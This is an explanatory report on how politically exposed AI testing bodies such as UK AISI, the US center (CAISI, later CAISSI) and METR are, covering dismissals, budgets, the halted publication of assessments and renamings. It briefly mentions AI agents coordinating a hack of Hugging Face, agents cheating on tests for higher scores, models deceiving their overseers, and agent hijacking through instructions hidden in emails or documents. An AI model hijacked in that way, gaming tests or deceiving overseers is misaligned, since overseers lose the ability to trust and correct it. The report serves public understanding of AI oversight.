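# How politically vulnerable are AI safety nonprofits and government AI testing institutes?

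## Who tests AI systems for danger, and who could stop them?

AI evaluators are outside organizations that test AI companies' systems or safety practices. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network. They also test whether an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, would work around the people who supervise it. The companies run such tests too, but a company that has spent heavily on a new model has a strong reason to release it. Outside testers give governments and the public a second opinion.

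Some evaluators are government offices and others are private nonprofits. Few have any legal right to test AI systems. They depend on a minister, an annual budget, a handful of donors or the consent of the companies they examine, and any of these can change at short notice.

### The organizations

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and AI companies let it test leading models before release. It provides test results to governments and companies, publishes research, and releases free testing software for other researchers.

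Its American counterpart is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce. It has had three names, and "the US center" here refers to it under any of them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties under the latest name, which include testing AI systems for national security risks, evaluating the abilities of foreign systems and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The center produces testing guidance and assessments of particular models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

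Neither the US center, CAISI, nor its UK counterpart, UK AISI, can order a company to do anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as an office with strong technical staff whose advice officials and companies have no legal duty to follow. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. In 2026, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about the testing of their new models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

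The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It publishes measurements of what agents can do and assessments of companies. METR's *Why donate?* describes one such assessment, a Frontier Risk Report on the agents that AI companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, works mainly on ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, but it also investigates accidents. In August 2026 its chief scientist and two METR staff members published an account of how OpenAI agents had coordinated a days-long hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

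Encode is a small advocacy team that campaigns for laws and does no testing itself. The laws it backs create work for evaluators and information for them to check. Encode helped pass an Illinois act that requires outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety practices, and a New York act that gives those companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also faces several of the same pressures as the testing groups.

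Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them, used to be a nonprofit. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the charity that had housed it, to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public mission. According to The Star's *Explainer-Why OpenAI plans transition to public benefit corporation* (2024), such companies get no special tax exemption, and the law requires their boards only to "balance" the mission against profit. Apollo has taken money from investors and reserved two board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first, though one of the seats will exist only when the board grows. Apollo has no tax exemption for a government to threaten, but investors now own part of it, whereas METR's donors own no part of METR.

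### Five levers

An outsider could try to stop or silence an evaluator in five ways: remove its leaders, cut its money, block its publications, end its access to AI systems, or abolish it or redefine its role. State auditors, who examine the governments that pay them, have long worried about the same threats. The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, calls for secure tenure for the head of the office, financial autonomy, freedom to decide what to publish and when, unrestricted access to information, and a basis in law.

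**Leadership.** Whoever appoints the head of an evaluator can usually also dismiss them. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the US center, according to Transformer. Some officials can legally be dismissed only for stated reasons such as misconduct, but the speed of Burns's removal suggests that the center's director has no such protection. It also suggests that the formal chain of command doesn't reliably show who can dismiss the director. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly with him. At a nonprofit, the board chooses the director, and ministers have no vote.

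Congress usually funds US agencies one year at a time, and its appropriation for the US center is $10 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the center's, largely because it counts a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, as part of the center's funding.

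Congress can leave an office short of money without voting to cut its budget. In June 2026 some House members wanted to amend a bill then in committee to give the center much more than $20 million a year. A House rule stops such a bill from exceeding a ceiling that the Appropriations Committee sets. That ceiling was $20 million, and the amendments were dropped before anyone formally offered them. Even the $20 million would have been only an authorization, which is permission to spend up to that amount. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a later appropriation.

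Nonprofits depend on donors. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, so it relies on foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. It also lists UK AISI as a funder, so UK government spending decisions can affect its budget.

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments of AI models, though the testing continued. Such a halt is easy to impose and hard to see from outside. The staff keep their jobs and the companies keep cooperating, but the public no longer learns the results. The halt does not cover everything the center writes. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives a person attempting a task.

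Evaluators mostly see unreleased models through voluntary testing agreements, contracts under which an AI company lets an evaluator test its systems although no law requires it. The US center has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The government also has some influence over this access, since the center renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary.

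AI companies give METR access and large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of a model. If a company stopped, METR could still buy its public product, but could not examine the agents the company runs internally, which are the whole subject of METR's Frontier Risk Report.

**Legal existence.** Executive decisions changed the names and focus of both government institutes. When a president, minister or department creates an office by executive decision, a successor can abolish or remake it in the same way. After a presidential order of October 2023, the US Department of Commerce "established, staffed and stood up" what was then the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 it announced the institute's new name and purpose in a press release. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records that British ministers had renamed and refocused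 their institute four months earlier.

The usual remedy is codification, which means writing an office and its duties into legislation so that the executive alone cannot abolish it. One example is the bill that met the $20 million ceiling, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish an AI testing center inside NIST and would list the center's duties in statute for five years.

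A minister cannot abolish a nonprofit, but the government can take away the legal status that many nonprofits hold. In the United States, 501(c)(3) status exempts a charity from income tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income. ProPublica, a news organization with a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists the purposes that qualify, including scientific and educational work and, most relevant to AI testing, "testing for public safety". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, can revoke the status. A charity that loses it can continue to exist, but its donors can no longer deduct their gifts.

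The threat does not affect every group equally. Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists Redwood as a 501(c)(3) organization. Congress.wiki, a secondary source, describes Encode as a 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare groups. Donors to such groups cannot deduct their gifts, as ProPublica's *American Encore Inc* notes of an unrelated 501(c)(4). If Congress.wiki's description is right, Encode's donors have no deduction to lose.

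### Political pressure and ordinary accountability

Governments, legislatures and donors routinely use these levers for ordinary reasons. An elected government may decide that a testing institute should concentrate on security, as the British government did, and voters can judge it for that. A legislature must divide a limited budget, and a tax agency must check that charities do charitable work. Auditors accept that independence comes with obligations. PASAI's *SAI independence checklist*, guidance from an association of Pacific audit offices, advises auditors to offer full accountability for their spending in return for more freedom.

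The auditing standards of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, offer a workable way to separate accountability from pressure. Examples of "undue influence" in GAO's *Independence* include the power to overrule an auditor on what a report should contain, threats to replace auditors because someone disagrees with their conclusions, and pressure on their jobs for reasons other than incompetence, misconduct or a lack of need for the work. In each case, someone is reacting to findings or trying to shape them. Choosing what an evaluator studies is normally accountability, but punishing it for its findings or deciding what it may report is pressure.

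Real cases, including the Burns dismissal, are often harder to classify. A government may choose its own officials. GAO also regards recent employment at the audited organization as a possible threat to independence, so the White House could reasonably have objected to a former Anthropic researcher judging Anthropic's models. But GAO's suggested remedy for such conflicts is to take the person off the audit concerned, which is narrower than dismissal. Transformer attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. If that was the motive, the dismissal was a form of pressure.

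The halt to the center's assessments is similarly hard to judge. Officials might reasonably hold back a report that would teach attackers how to exploit a weakness, but they would normally be expected to give that reason, at least in general terms. ABC News reports that members of Congress were asking in August why the assessments had stopped. Likewise, an IRS examination of a charity is accountability if it applies rules that bind every charity, but it would be pressure if it began because the charity's research had embarrassed an official, even if the examiners then found a fault.

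The comparison with auditors is limited because GAO was concerned with auditors of public programs, who may be examining the people who fund them. The US center examines companies, so its superiors have less to fear from its reports. They still have reason to care, because the center's duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and a damaging assessment of an American model would make that job harder.

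Distance from political leaders protects evaluators from interference, but it also makes them easier to ignore. ABC News reports that officials at the US center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of 2026 lend the second view some support. The center sits several layers down in the Commerce Department, and it played only a peripheral part when the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. UK AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across its government than the US center has.

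### Who holds each lever

The holders differ between public and private evaluators, except that AI companies control access for both.

| Lever | Government institute | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The minister or department head; for the US center, in practice also the White House | Its own board |
| Money | The legislature, and the department that passes the money on | Foundations and individual donors, sometimes a government |
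| Publication | The department above it | Its own board, within any confidentiality terms it has accepted from a company |
| Access | AI companies, through voluntary testing agreements | AI companies, through voluntary testing agreements |
| Legal existence | The executive, if an executive decision created the office; the legislature, if a law did | Its own board; the IRS controls only the tax exemption |

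## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The executive branch has renamed the US center twice, in June 2025 and in the autumn of 2026, without a vote in Congress either time. The first renaming came with a narrower mission. The second changed little except the wording, because it followed from a government-wide presidential order about vocabulary. The center's appropriation stayed at $10 million a year throughout.

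### From the founding to the first renaming

At the start of November 2023 the Department of Commerce announced, at President Biden's direction, that it would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists a broad set of tasks, including developing standards for testing models, authenticating AI-generated content, reducing discrimination by algorithms and protecting privacy.

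The institute was closely tied to President Biden, who created it. Its first leader, Elizabeth Kelly, came from his White House, where she had helped design his executive order on AI, according to the Department of Commerce's announcement of her appointment. In May 2024, as an international AI summit opened in Seoul, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published the institute's strategy and a plan for a global network of similar institutes. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* adds that the institute had recently set up a presence in the San Francisco area, close to the companies whose models it would test. By the end of its first year, the institute also had a consortium of about 280 members.

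President Trump repealed Biden's order soon after he took office, and the news site FedScoop described the later renaming as part of the same effort to put his own mark on AI policy. Kelly left in February 2025, and the institute did not take part in that month's AI summit in Paris. The administration was then reported to be planning layoffs at NIST, which would also have affected the institute. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, described the protests that followed.

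The institute survived the renaming and stayed inside NIST, and Congress gave it as much money the next year as it had the year before. Staff losses are harder to judge from outside, because NIST's later overview of the center gives no staff numbers.

By late May the administration had decided to keep the office and was choosing a name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name. An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The six duties that Commerce published with the new name also omit the word "safety."

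### Lutnick's reasons

The Department of Commerce called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CIO Dive quoted Lutnick's two reasons for the change. He wanted Commerce to use its scientific expertise to understand fast-developing American and foreign AI systems and find the threats in them. He also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

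In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop those standards from limiting anyone. The complaint about regulation also doesn't fit the institute well, because the institute had no power to regulate.

Lutnick's remarks at an awards ceremony a week earlier suggest a more coherent position. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would answer without regulating. On that reading, he objected to testing only as a first step toward rules.

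### The old and new missions

The table compares Akin Gump's summary of the institute's founding tasks with its June 2025 duties, as reprinted by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy.

| Subject | Founding tasks, November 2023 | Duties since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for safety and for testing models; best practices for evaluating and reducing risks | Guidelines for measuring and improving security; help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
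| Risks to test for | The safety and trustworthiness of advanced AI in general | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Ways to authenticate it | None |
| Discrimination by algorithms | Ways to reduce it | None |
| Privacy | Support for AI that preserves it | None |
| Researchers and industry | A setting in which researchers can share information | Joint research and voluntary agreements, with the center as industry's main contact in government |
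| Adversaries' AI systems | None | Tests for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways into a system); assessments of international AI competition |
| Other governments | Collaboration with similar bodies abroad | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; US dominance of international standards |

SSTI reprinted all six duties, so the blanks in the right-hand column show that the center lost its tasks on AI-generated content, discrimination and privacy. The blank in the middle column is weaker evidence, because Akin Gump was summarizing and may have left something out.

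Other parts of NIST still do some of the dropped work. A March presentation to the agency's outside advisers (NIST, 2026) shows that its Information Technology Laboratory, a separate and larger unit, runs evaluations of AI-generated text, images and video, including deepfakes. The administration not only dropped the task on discrimination but also asked NIST, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

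"Demonstrable" may turn out to be the most important word that Commerce added. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps someone write an attack on a computer network, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a model would escape its developer's control. A superior who read the word strictly could therefore rule out work on much of what safety researchers care about. The center's staff have not read it so strictly. They published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, and NIST has since issued the staff's advice on preparing for incidents while a model is still in training or under evaluation.

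### How much of the work survived

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, on "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the center's continued focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from both American and foreign systems. A month after his first piece, Carvao argued instead that the new name marked a shift away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public, and toward speed and global competition.

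NIST's March 2026 presentation, nine months after the change, supports Carson on the technical work. The center had agreements with three leading AI companies that gave it privileged access to models before and after release. The companies waived their terms of service so that the center's staff could try to break the models' safeguards. The center tested models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and chaired a taskforce on those risks whose members included the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. It had research agreements with METR, the think tank RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, among others. The consortium had grown slightly, to more than 290 organizations.

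The same presentation supports Carvao's account of the work's purpose. It lists five areas of focus for the center. The first is helping AI spread through the American economy, and two others concern the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China. The area closest to the founding mission is support for the "secure deployment" of American AI. The consortium's focus changed too, and NIST now says the consortium will concentrate on innovation and adoption.

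The center's work on agent hijacking combines the old methods with the new purpose. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them. The institute published its first experiments on this in January 2025, using a copy of an office software suite that its staff had built from scratch. The center later developed an automated system that searches for increasingly effective attacks and measures how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST presented the results as a comparison between countries, in which Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones.

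Lutnick announced the new priorities openly and did not present them as a response to any particular finding. The June 2025 change therefore looks more like ordinary political direction than punishment. But it gave the center a stake in the success of American companies, whose models it also has to judge.

### The second renaming

The center was still called CAISI when members of Congress discussed its budget in July 2026. The change began that September, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). On September 29, about a week after the speech, he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super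 Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that made "super intelligence" the official term.

NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the web page that introduces the agency's AI work, was last modified on September 30. By October 12, Reuters was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The center must have taken its present name within those two weeks.

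The order applies far beyond the center, requiring agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on data privacy and AI, points out in *AI by any other name?* that the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The center's testing agreements with companies therefore presumably remain unchanged. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing laws.

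None of this suggests that the White House was targeting the center. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) follows the same change through the Department of Defense. The motive seems to have been public relations. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to improve AI's image. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term, although Trump has called people who avoid the new one "the enemy".

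NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the center's name and also put innovation ahead of standards. The center's mission barely changed. NIST's current page lists the same six duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that two duties used to name the Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner on standards, and now refer only to "NIST staff". That might reflect some internal reorganization, but it doesn't reduce the center's own role. Technical work has continued under the new name, including the draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

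### The money

Neither renaming came with a budget cut. The center received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the first full budget year after Trump returned to office. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it had received the same amount in each of the two previous years. The threat to NIST in early 2025 therefore did not reduce the center's own budget. MacKenzie notes that the president's budget outline in spring 2025 proposed to maintain funding for AI research.

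The center's budget stayed flat while its work grew. The AI Action Plan named NIST in more than 25 recommendations, and several of these fell to the center, including evaluations of Chinese models and work on security standards for AI data centers. At a House hearing in July 2026, Kratsios said the center could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted to attract them for limited "tours of duty" in government. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill to codify the center, thought it would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

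The center's two-year, $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to federal agencies to improve their computer systems. If the money arrives evenly, it raises the center's resources from $10 million to about $15 million a year for those two years. The loan is weaker support than an appropriation because it ends after two years and has to be repaid. Executive branch officials also decide which projects the fund supports, so a larger share of the center's money now depends on the administration's goodwill.

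### Which levers the renamings pulled

In the first renaming, Lutnick made limited use of the government's power over the office's legal existence, keeping the office but redefining its job. The second renaming made even less use of that power and changed little besides the name.

The center's leadership and publishing changed at different times from its name, and for other reasons. Kelly had left four months before the first renaming. The center kept publishing assessments of AI models for about a year afterwards, until the administration stopped them in June 2026, three months before the order on "super intelligence". Companies kept giving the center access to their models, and Congress kept its appropriation at the same level.

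Both changes were still worryingly easy to make. Lutnick dropped three of the institute's tasks in a day without asking Congress. A future secretary could drop the tests for biological and chemical weapons the same way without changing the name.

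## Who has controlled the US center's leadership and publications in 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was formally in charge of the US center throughout 2026, but White House officials reportedly forced out one director in April and, in June, stopped the center from publishing assessments of AI models. By November, the center's officials had reportedly been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, so the table shows how each event became known.

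| Date in 2026 | Event | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce chooses Collin Burns as director, and he loses the post within days; Chris Fall replaces him | Commerce confirmed Fall's selection; accounts of who dropped Burns conflict |
| May 5 | Commerce announces agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Public announcement |
| By May 11 | Commerce removes the announcement from its website | Reporters checked the site; no official explanation |
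| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on testing advanced AI | Public document |
| June 9 | Officials have reportedly told the center to stop publishing model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| Mid-June | Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic's newest models | Public action |
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd asks White House officials to let the center publish | Public letter |
| July 17 | The center publishes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 | Public document |
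| July 20 | Fall resigns; NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head | Commerce confirmed it |
| October 12 | The White House reportedly plans to take over supervision of three senior officials | Unnamed officials |
| November 8 | The center's officials have reportedly received a request to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

### Two directors in three months

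Accounts differ on whether Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, ever started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on April 23 that he was still "in the onboarding process" when Commerce chose Fall. The story first said that Burns would leave the center, which Mitchell later corrected. Transformer reports that he was removed four days into his tenure, and ABC News reports that the government hired and fired him within days. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that he was asked to resign.

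These versions mostly fit together. Burns had probably started work, since officials would normally ask for a resignation only from someone who already held the post. But a new employee can still be filling in forms four days into a job, so Commerce could describe him as a candidate it had decided against.

Accounts differ on who decided to remove Burns. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had chosen a different direction. According to the Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, the White House removed him after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Transformer also attributes the decision to the White House, but gives no source.

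A later report suggests how both accounts could be true. According to Reuters, an unnamed senior Commerce official told The Information in October that about six months earlier, around April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the center with him. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the official's dates are right, Lutnick was sharing control of the center with the White House at about the time Burns lost the job, and the department could have announced a decision that the White House had made.

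Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned on July 20 after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios but gave no reason. In Axios' *Scoop*, an unnamed Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. That may be so, but in its April statement to Mitchell, Commerce called Fall "the next Director" and did not mention a temporary term. Raman had become director of NIST only on June 30, about three weeks before Fall resigned.

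Commerce expected to name a successor within weeks. Almost sixteen weeks later, on November 8, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader. Raman was still its acting director while also running NIST, so the center had no full-time leader while other officials were deciding its future.

### The vanished announcement

On May 5 Commerce announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated them as a sharp change for an administration that had favored fast innovation over safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted the department's press release, in which the center said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The center had made few of these results public.

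The announcement was online for less than a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that on May 11 the link led to an error message, and later to the center's home page. One person familiar with the situation told Axios that the center's staff were told to take the page down and given no explanation. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) adds that neither the White House nor Commerce would comment on the record about the reason or about whether the testing program was continuing.

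The center seems to have kept testing leading models. Transformer reported this after the page disappeared, citing two people familiar with the center's role. The most likely explanation for the page's removal is a dispute over which part of the government should test models. Some officials wanted the work done in Commerce, and others wanted it in the national security agencies. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third group, pro-industry aides, and reports that Trump abandoned a planned executive order at the last minute. A public page presenting Commerce as the government's tester would have been awkward while that dispute was unsettled. This explanation is an inference that no official has confirmed.

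### What the June order gave to other agencies

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The order gave the main new testing job to officials outside Commerce. According to Budd's (2026) letter, the treasury secretary must build a "classified benchmarking process" with the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks. The process will measure how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers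 and researchers.

The Treasury is a surprising member of this group because it is not a technical agency, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become an important figure in AI policy. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and critical infrastructure operators trusted him as a "sober actor" (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). Gizmodo reports that The Wall Street Journal called the order a win for Bessent and Cairncross.

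The center's duties allow for this arrangement. NIST assigns it "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, which it could continue while the other agencies ran secret tests of cyber abilities. The two programs would still overlap on cyberattacks, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. Reuters reported in October that the center plays a role in the framework.

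### Which reports stopped

On June 9 the Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that putting the president's AI agenda into practice was "a whole-of-government effort", without confirming or denying the pause.

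Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He only copied Lutnick, although the center is in Lutnick's department, which suggests that Budd also thought the White House was making the decision. He agreed that the NSA's skills were essential and that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that publication helps researchers and companies, and that the center's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made the letter public four days later.

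CAISI (2026) finished another assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, on July 8 and published it on July 17, more than five weeks after the reported halt. The June 16 date that appears in descriptions of the report is when the model's developer, Z.ai, released it.

No public source explains the exception. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, since Budd and others valued those reports as a warning to American buyers. They may instead have exempted open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them, so a report reveals little that a determined attacker couldn't find out alone. Or they may have approved this report individually, perhaps in response to Budd's letter three weeks earlier.

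A full end to the halt is less likely. ABC News reported in November that it was still in force. GLM-5.2 is the only item under "News and Updates" on NIST's page for the center, and that page has been updated with the name introduced in the autumn. ABC News also reports that members of Congress were asking in August about the missing reports on "certain AI systems", which fits a partial halt.

The evidence suggests that the center stopped publishing assessments of particular models, with at least one exception, but continued to publish general research and guidance. NIST has continued to issue the center's guidance, such as the draft on measuring uplift. ABC News's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too strong.

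The exception matters because of the findings in the GLM-5.2 report. The center judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system at its release. Its general abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping write software that exploits security flaws, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The full report also includes some findings in the model's favor, including that it may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models the center had tested.

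This information is useful, and nothing suggests that it is inaccurate. But if officials release assessments of Chinese models and withhold those of American ones, the public will get a distorted picture even if every published report is correct. Readers would learn where Chinese safeguards fail but would have to rely mainly on American companies for information about American safeguards. The two earlier evaluations cited in Budd's letter, from September 2025 and May 2026, were also about DeepSeek's models. The center's published assessments may therefore have leaned toward Chinese systems before the halt. If so, the halt mainly blocked reports on American models that the public had never received regularly.

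### The export controls on Anthropic's models

A few days after the reported halt, Commerce imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models, over concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had to take them offline. Sy and Hudgins, of the PBS NewsHour, called the move unprecedented. The department lifted the controls within three weeks.

Transformer reports that the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, even though the center belongs to the department that imposed the controls and its staff test models for exactly the abilities at issue. The center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. The people who competed to shape the decision included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David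 Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department signed the controls, apparently had less influence. Axios reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

Transformer, citing Politico, lists Cairncross, Lutnick, Bessent and several White House aides among the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, but nobody from the center or NIST. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. The center also had a marginal part in the government's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

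The center may have had more influence at the end of the dispute. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the center's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic strengthened its safeguards during the dispute and the center tested the changes, the center's results could have helped the officials who wanted to lift the controls, but no public account shows that they did.

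The quotation also shows a drawback of the publication halt. Anthropic had an interest in reporting a favorable result and was free to do so, while the center was reportedly under orders to publish nothing about such models. Outsiders therefore had the company's description of the tests but not the center's account of what its staff had tried and whether any attacks had worked.

### Toward the White House

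In early October Trump gave the White House AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. According to Reuters, his task is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

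A week later, The Information reported that the White House planned to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. It did not name them. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Neither the White House nor Commerce was immediately available to comment to Reuters.

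Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried on November 8, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

The two reports may describe the same change at different stages. The Information, citing a White House official and a Commerce official, described a plan to move particular people. The AP, citing former officials, described a change already under way but did not say which office was involved. Both sets of sources said White House officials were taking a larger part in running the center. Neither report shows that the government has formally transferred the center, which was still part of Commerce, with Raman as its acting head.

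### Is closer control good for the center?

Part of the argument for secrecy is that some models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software, which is why Anthropic at first gave Mythos to only about 40 organizations. Some reports could also teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. Companies grant access voluntarily, and they may share more if they know that embarrassing results will stay private. Officials ordered the pause while the government was building a classified testing process, so a temporary stop could have been a reasonable way to avoid releasing something that the government would soon treat as secret.

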